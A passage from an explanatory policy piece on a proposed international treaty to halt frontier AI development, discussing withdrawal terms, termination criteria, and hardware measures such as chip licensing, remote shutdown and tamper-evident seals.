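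Chips already in a refusing state would keep working, though they would wear out or become obsolete within several years. Better algorithms may help that state more. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the level at which the draft begins monitoring. The draft bans research into such improvements, but the ban would not bind scientists in non-member countries. Persuasion's *Time for a Global Moratorium on Superintelligence* warns that within a few years the resources for building superintelligence may be too small to monitor.

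### Leaving the agreement

Article XV of the MIRI draft lets a member leave on the same grounds as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but with twelve months' notice instead of three. During that year, the member must hand over its large groups of AI chips and its chip-making machines, or make them permanently unusable. After it leaves, members can still use Article XII against it.

These terms would work well on a small country that was willing to follow the withdrawal procedure, but a government that thought its rivals were cheating would be very unlikely to spend a year giving up its chips before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States would be much harder to punish than North Korea. Congress would also have to accept in advance that the country might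 have to dismantle its own data centres in order to leave.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends letting members withdraw on four months' notice. Finke reasons that if a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and began to build a data centre, a member could still leave in time to stay ahead, because the fastest such project so far took about four months. This notice period is shorter than those in most of the 86 agreements Finke compares it with. It would make joining more attractive to a nervous government but leave the other members little time to react to a withdrawal.

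Members could sometimes leave a treaty even if it had no exit clause. The Vienna Convention allows this if all the parties consent, if they intended to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw. A state can also cite a fundamental change of circumstances, but only one that the parties did not foresee. Finke thinks an outsider on the verge of overtaking the members might qualify. That would be hard to argue under a treaty like MIRI's, whose detailed rules for this danger suggest that the parties foresaw it.

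Members would also want to know when the restrictions would end for everyone. None of the arms control and environmental treaties that Finke reviewed sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke proposes a fixed period during which a new organisation works out what would make further development safe. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, such as a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend). They expect the halt could last for decades. A government with doubts about the danger might accept a five-year ban but not an open-ended one.

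### Switching off another country's chips

Some technical measures would make it harder to leave an agreement or cheat on it. Scher and colleagues mention devices that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's AI chips, though their draft does not require them. Another option is to build licensing into each chip, which would perform a set number of computing operations and then stop until it received a new digitally signed licence. If a country left the agreement, the others could stop signing licences for its chips.

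Ansari reviewed 20 hardware controls and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. A secure way to count operations on the chip could take 18 months to four years to develop, and getting enough of the new chips into use could take another four years. By then, chip production may no longer be concentrated in a few friendly countries.

Ansari also names national sovereignty as a main obstacle. Under the MIRI draft, foreign inspectors need the host's permission to enter, and the host can refuse and accept the consequences. A foreign government that controls the licences can act without the host's cooperation. It could stop a dangerous training run, but it could also stop the AI systems that the host's hospitals, banks and army rely on, perhaps during an unrelated dispute over tariffs. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20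 chips had hidden tracking or shutdown functions. Nvidia denied that they did, but the suspicion gave Chinese buyers another reason to choose Huawei.

A shared switch might be more acceptable than an American one. If each licence needed signatures from several governments, any one of them could still cut off a country by refusing to sign. If a majority of signatures were enough, either the United States or China could lose a vote and have its chips disabled, which their vetoes in the MIRI draft are meant to prevent.

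Ansari would accept hardware that could be tampered with, as long as it reliably showed the tampering, like the seals that nuclear inspectors put on equipment. Other governments would then get a warning rather than a way to switch the hardware off, and would still have to decide how to respond.
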